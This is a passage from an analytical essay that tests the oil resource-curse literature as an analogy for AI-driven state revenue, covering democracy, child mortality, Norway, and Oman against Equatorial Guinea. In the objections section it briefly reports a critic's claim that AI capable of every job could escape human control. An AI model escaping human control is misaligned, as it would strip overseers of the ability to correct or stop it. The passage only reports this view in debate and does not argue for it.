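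| Years | Countries with over $500 of oil per person | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 0.74% | 3.51% |

At the later rates, a major oil producer has a 14 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within twenty years, compared with 51 per cent for other countries.

The effect looks smaller after allowing for other differences between countries. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. The estimate is imprecise because it depends so much on the starting year. They calculate that oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. Nationalisation is a plausible reason for the change, but they say they cannot prove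 it without better data.

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that the effect is general. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have been split between the two. Smith and Waldner attribute most of the apparent curse to the small monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, which they consider an example of survivorship bias.

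To see how this could happen, suppose there are ten small monarchies. Four find oil, win foreign protection and become separate countries, while a large kingdom without oil absorbs the other six. A researcher who counts countries will find four monarchies with oil and one without, although oil did not turn any of them into a monarchy. Methodologists call this *endogenous selection* because oil affected which places became countries. When Smith and Waldner correct for it, they no longer find a political resource curse, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

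But the Gulf monarchies are not the only oil-rich autocracies. Ross reports that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully become democratic, and that Russia, Angola and Gabon are among those that failed. Reverse causation is also unlikely to explain the pattern. Oil companies invest less in badly governed countries, so if oil had no political effect, we should find less production there. Ahmadov's (2013) *Oil, Democracy, and Context* combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though the link varied considerably by region and institutions. Most of the evidence suggests that oil has helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980, but it is much less clear that oil turns democracies into autocracies.

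### Oil, health and schooling

The evidence is more mixed on living standards, the outcome in Drago and Laine's argument. Wigley (2017) compared 167 countries in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* and found that those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths among children under five. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* links giant oil discoveries to higher infant mortality in a sample of 136 countries.

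Brock Smith found nearly the opposite. Seventeen countries, including Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, had few known resources in 1950 and later became rich in them. After production took off, their income per person rose about 36 per cent relative to countries in the same region that stayed resource-poor. Schooling increased and infant mortality fell, though democracy weakened. Nearly all of these benefits went to developing countries. The design is good because geology and drilling technology largely determined who found oil and when.

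Some of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Eibl and Hertog (2023) note in *From Rents to Welfare* that most studies of oil and welfare compare oil states with other countries at the same income, although oil raised that income. Suppose that a country with an income of $2,000 per person loses 100 of every 1,000 children. It finds oil, its income rises to $10,000, and child deaths fall to 60 per 1,000. Other countries with an income of $10,000 lose 30. The country now loses 40 fewer children per 1,000 than it did before oil, but 30 more than countries that are equally rich.

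Both comparisons are legitimate, but they support different claims. Comparing an oil country with equally rich countries shows that its government does less for its people than it could afford. Comparing it with its own past shows whether oil made people worse off, and on Brock Smith's evidence it usually didn't. Drago and Laine predict that most people will end up unable to support themselves, which is a claim that people will become worse off, but most of their evidence supports the claim that governments do less than they could afford.

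According to *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021), oil is also particularly likely to harm children in undemocratic countries whose leaders do not expect to stay in power long. Such leaders tend to spend oil money on their supporters, because clinics and schools take too long to help the leaders themselves.

### Norway as the deviant case

Norway has a lot of oil and some of the highest living standards in the world. Drago and Laine credit its institutions and quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil. The claim then becomes that oil harms a country unless it already has strong democratic institutions.

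*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) offers some support for this version. It compares each of 12 oil countries with a weighted average of similar countries without oil. Oil harmed democracy in most of the 12, but not in countries that were already very democratic. Botswana and Venezuela, which are outside this group, fit this version less well. Botswana was poor and newly independent when it began mining diamonds, yet it has stayed democratic and grown rich by African standards, so a country does not need Norway's long history to do well with resource wealth. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while it lived off oil, and then became an autocracy.

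Rich democracies may not be entirely immune either. Smith and Waldner describe a study by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe of American states as far back as the 1920s, which found that states with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. This is relevant to AI because the leading companies are mostly American, but less competitive elections are still far from dictatorship.

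Norway has a more basic limit as a precedent. If oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue, the other 70 per cent comes largely from people who work and spend. Norwegian governments have always needed productive citizens. Their good record may be due to this need as much as to their institutions, and it can't show what a democracy would do if it could pay for everything without its people's work.

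### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Drago and Laine take their best comparison from Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were desperately poor around 1970, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. From 1995 to 2014 both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person, but child survival improved far more in Oman.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Sultan Qaboos, from 1970 | Teodoro Obiang, from 1979 |
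| Deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Average for the region | 32 | 89 |
| Average yearly fall, 1971–2010 | 7.1% | 2.2% |

(Eibl and Hertog call the Omani figures child mortality and the others infant mortality. If the second series really leaves out older children, the true gap is even wider.)

Eibl and Hertog expect the rulers of oil states to keep the money for themselves unless they fear that an organised mass movement will take over the central government. A ruler facing that threat can easily buy off the population, because oil money can pay for both soldiers and schools. They don't expect separatist movements to have this effect, since a region that wants to leave is hard to win over with better national services.

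They checked these steps against British diplomatic records from Oman. Oil income began in the 1960s under Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, who spent very little of it on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. Left-wing rebels in the south were by then fighting to overthrow him, and in 1970 a second group attacked the army in the north. Qaboos deposed his father that July with British help. Oman went from 3 schools in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and confidential reports describe Qaboos as convinced that his rule depended on rapid development.

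This is strong evidence for the mechanism in one country. It also shows that a threat alone is not enough, since Said faced the same rebels and refused to spend. The threat led to spending because it led to his replacement by someone who was willing to spend.

The comparison between the two countries is weaker. It follows the *method of difference*, which John Stuart Mill described in 1843. If an outcome occurs in only one of two cases, and the cases differ in only one circumstance, then that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it. Mill doubted that anyone could use the method on whole societies, because no two differ in only one circumstance.

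A short calculation shows how demanding the method is. Suppose that ten yes-or-no circumstances could affect child survival, each independent and equally likely to be present or absent. The probability that two countries match on all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The 49 oil producers of 2006 make 1,176 pairs, so we should expect about one perfect match, and that pair would also have to differ in the suspected cause. With fifteen circumstances, the probability falls to 1 in 32,768, and we should expect no match.

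Oman and Equatorial Guinea are far from a perfect match. Malaria is widespread in Equatorial Guinea, and its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, killed or drove out much of the population before Obiang overthrew him. Oman had British advisers and rich neighbours that were already building hospitals. Most important, Oman has exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's production rose sharply only in the 1990s, a difference that the average rents for 1995–2014 don't show. By 2010 Oman had had oil money for more than forty years and Equatorial Guinea for less than twenty, so a fairer comparison would use Oman in about 1985. Oman would probably still do better, because Equatorial Guinea's child death rate in 2010 was above the average for its much poorer region, but the gap would be smaller.

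Eibl and Hertog also tested their explanation on countries around the world, counting a country as oil-rich if it consistently had at least $500 of oil rents per person. In oil states that faced a movement seeking to take over the government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in comparable oil states that faced no such movement. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. The main results held when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, which addresses one objection to the Omani case. However, the effect seems to come from left-wing movements, and it did not appear in countries that depended on minerals or foreign aid.

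Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil rulers who feel safe provide less welfare than rulers without oil, and they say their method can't establish this. But Drago and Laine's argument depends on that claim. The passage they quote to support it says that oil regimes should be narrow and corrupt, all else being equal, which is Eibl and Hertog's theoretical starting point and not a result.

### From oil revenue to AI revenue

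The finding about oil wealth that most plausibly carries over to AI is that revenue from outside the population helps autocrats stay in power and lets them neglect people they do not fear. Several steps in that mechanism could differ with AI.

| Step | Oil states | States rich in AI | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers earn large rents | Usually | Only if competition stays weak | Weakens it |
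| The state controls the rents | Since the 1970s | Mostly private companies so far | Weakens it for now |
| The revenue eventually falls | Usually | Not necessarily | Strengthens it |
| The state needs its people's labour | For some work | Perhaps hardly at all | Strengthens it |
| Repression depends on people | Yes | Perhaps less and less | Strengthens it |

If many companies sell similar AI systems, prices will fall towards cost, and the gains will go to customers instead of to a few sellers and the governments that tax them. Drago and Laine would answer that land, energy and chips will still be scarce. That is plausible, but the rents would then go to more owners in more countries. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they could lose income tax without gaining AI revenue, and oil states are a poor precedent for that.

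Andersen and Ross found no harm to democracy while private companies kept the oil money. The danger began when governments took control of it. If AI works the same way, a government that taxes AI heavily to support people who have lost their jobs will also become less dependent on those people. The government could reduce this danger by giving the money away under rules that are hard to change. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Drago and Laine reply that countries that pay a dividend like this could fall behind rivals that spend the money on AI.

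The remaining differences all make AI more dangerous. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* studies 36 countries whose oil production passed its peak. Their democracy scores were flat before the peak and rose significantly afterwards. If AI revenue keeps growing, countries that depend on it may never see a similar rise.

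Oil states also need people to run the ports and ministries and, above all, to serve in the army. Eibl and Hertog note that rulers who rely on repression risk defections from their own security forces. Soldiers and police officers have families and can refuse to fire. A ruler with loyal AI surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear rebellion or mutiny, and in Eibl and Hertog's account, fear led Oman to spend its oil money on schools. This is the strongest part of Drago and Laine's argument. It also means that judging by past oil states may lead us to underestimate the danger, because none of them has been able to rule without loyal people.

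### Objections and replies

Drago and Laine give three reasons why threats of revolt will not solve the problem. The incentive to neglect people remains, rulers who made concessions can withdraw them, and AI will let a state detect and defeat almost any rebellion. Their source contradicts the second reason. Eibl and Hertog find that welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives an opposition something to organise around. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but its government still provides generous services. The third reason is better, and if it is right, it also undermines this evidence that welfare lasts.

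Some people object that jobs such as teaching will always go to humans because parents want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents' wishes will not matter if nobody has a reason to fund the school. This reply counters the objection as stated, but it assumes that governments fund only what brings in money. Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on retired people, who pay less tax than workers and need more care. Retired people vote, which is part of the second reason Drago and Laine give for looking after people. A sceptic might answer that working people support pensions because they expect to retire too. Even so, the example shows that people can keep a claim on public money after they stop working.

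In an online discussion of the essays, one critic objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. The critic is right, and the authors' reply, which cited more theories of the resource curse, doesn't solve the problem. The same critic thought the scenario implausible because AI that could do every job would already be able to escape human control. The authors answered that they don't assume AI stops improving once it can do every job, and that people could still use AI to seize power if it stays under control. Their argument is best read as applying only if somebody still controls AI.

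Another critic thought that economic incentives act too slowly to matter, and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying are more urgent. The authors replied that such coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, but conceded that their essays mention propaganda only in passing. Oil states provide some evidence for both sides. Oman changed course within months of a coup, but a typical difference in school enrolment took years to appear.

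### The argument at its strongest

The evidence allows a narrower argument than the original:

1. Since about 1980, oil revenue under state control has helped autocracies to survive.
2. Autocrats with such revenue do less for their people than they could afford, unless they fear a mass movement.
3. AI could give a government revenue that never runs out and that requires few workers, and could also reduce its dependence on human soldiers and police.
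4. An autocracy in that position will therefore probably do less for its people, relative to what it can afford, than it does today.

The argument no longer relies on Congo, and it does not imply mass poverty. A rich enough country could neglect its people by this standard and still leave them better off than they are now.

The next table gives a rough confidence level for each claim. The numbers are judgements, and readers who weigh the studies differently may want to change them.

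| Claim | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Oil has helped autocracies survive since about 1980 | 80% | The Gulf monarchies may account for much of the effect |
| Oil autocracies do less for health and schooling than they could afford | 70% | Studies disagree about the right comparison |
| Oil has usually made ordinary people poorer than they would have been | 15% | Brock Smith's results point the other way |
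| An autocracy that meets the conditions in step 3 will do less for its people than it could afford, compared with today | 65% | AI may make welfare so cheap that rulers provide it anyway |
| An established democracy that meets them will do the same | 25% | No democracy has ever been in this position |

The last two figures assume that AI reaches this point, that governments capture the revenue, and that people still control the AI. A forecast would also need the probability that all three hold. The low figure for democracies is not very reassuring, because it is based on countries such as Norway that still needed their workers.

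Drago and Laine suggest watching for state revenue in rich countries starting to look like revenue in Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo. This would show that the cause is present but, since Norway is on the list, not that it is doing harm. A better answer to Alexander's question about what evidence should change our minds would track both the cause and the harm. If the share of revenue from wages falls sharply in several countries but their spending on health and schooling holds up for a decade, we should be less confident in the argument, especially if some of those countries are autocracies.

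### A checklist for arguments from history

1. Does each case meet the author's own definition? Norway and Congo get only about a third of their state revenue from resources.
2. Does the evidence measure the outcome in the claim? Most studies of oil measure democracy, but the claim is about living standards.
3. What is the comparison? Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries all relied on resources, and oil can look good or bad for children depending on which countries serve as the comparison.
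4. When did the cause begin in each case? Equatorial Guinea's oil boom started about 25 years after Oman's.
5. Did the cited source test the claim or assume it? Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil rulers who feel safe neglect their people.
6. Does the finding depend on one region or period? The link between oil and autocracy is hard to find before 1980 and may be weak outside the Gulf.
7. Which steps in the mechanism change with AI, and in which direction? Private ownership weakens the comparison with oil, and automated repression makes the danger greater.
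8. How confident is the author, and what evidence would lower that confidence?
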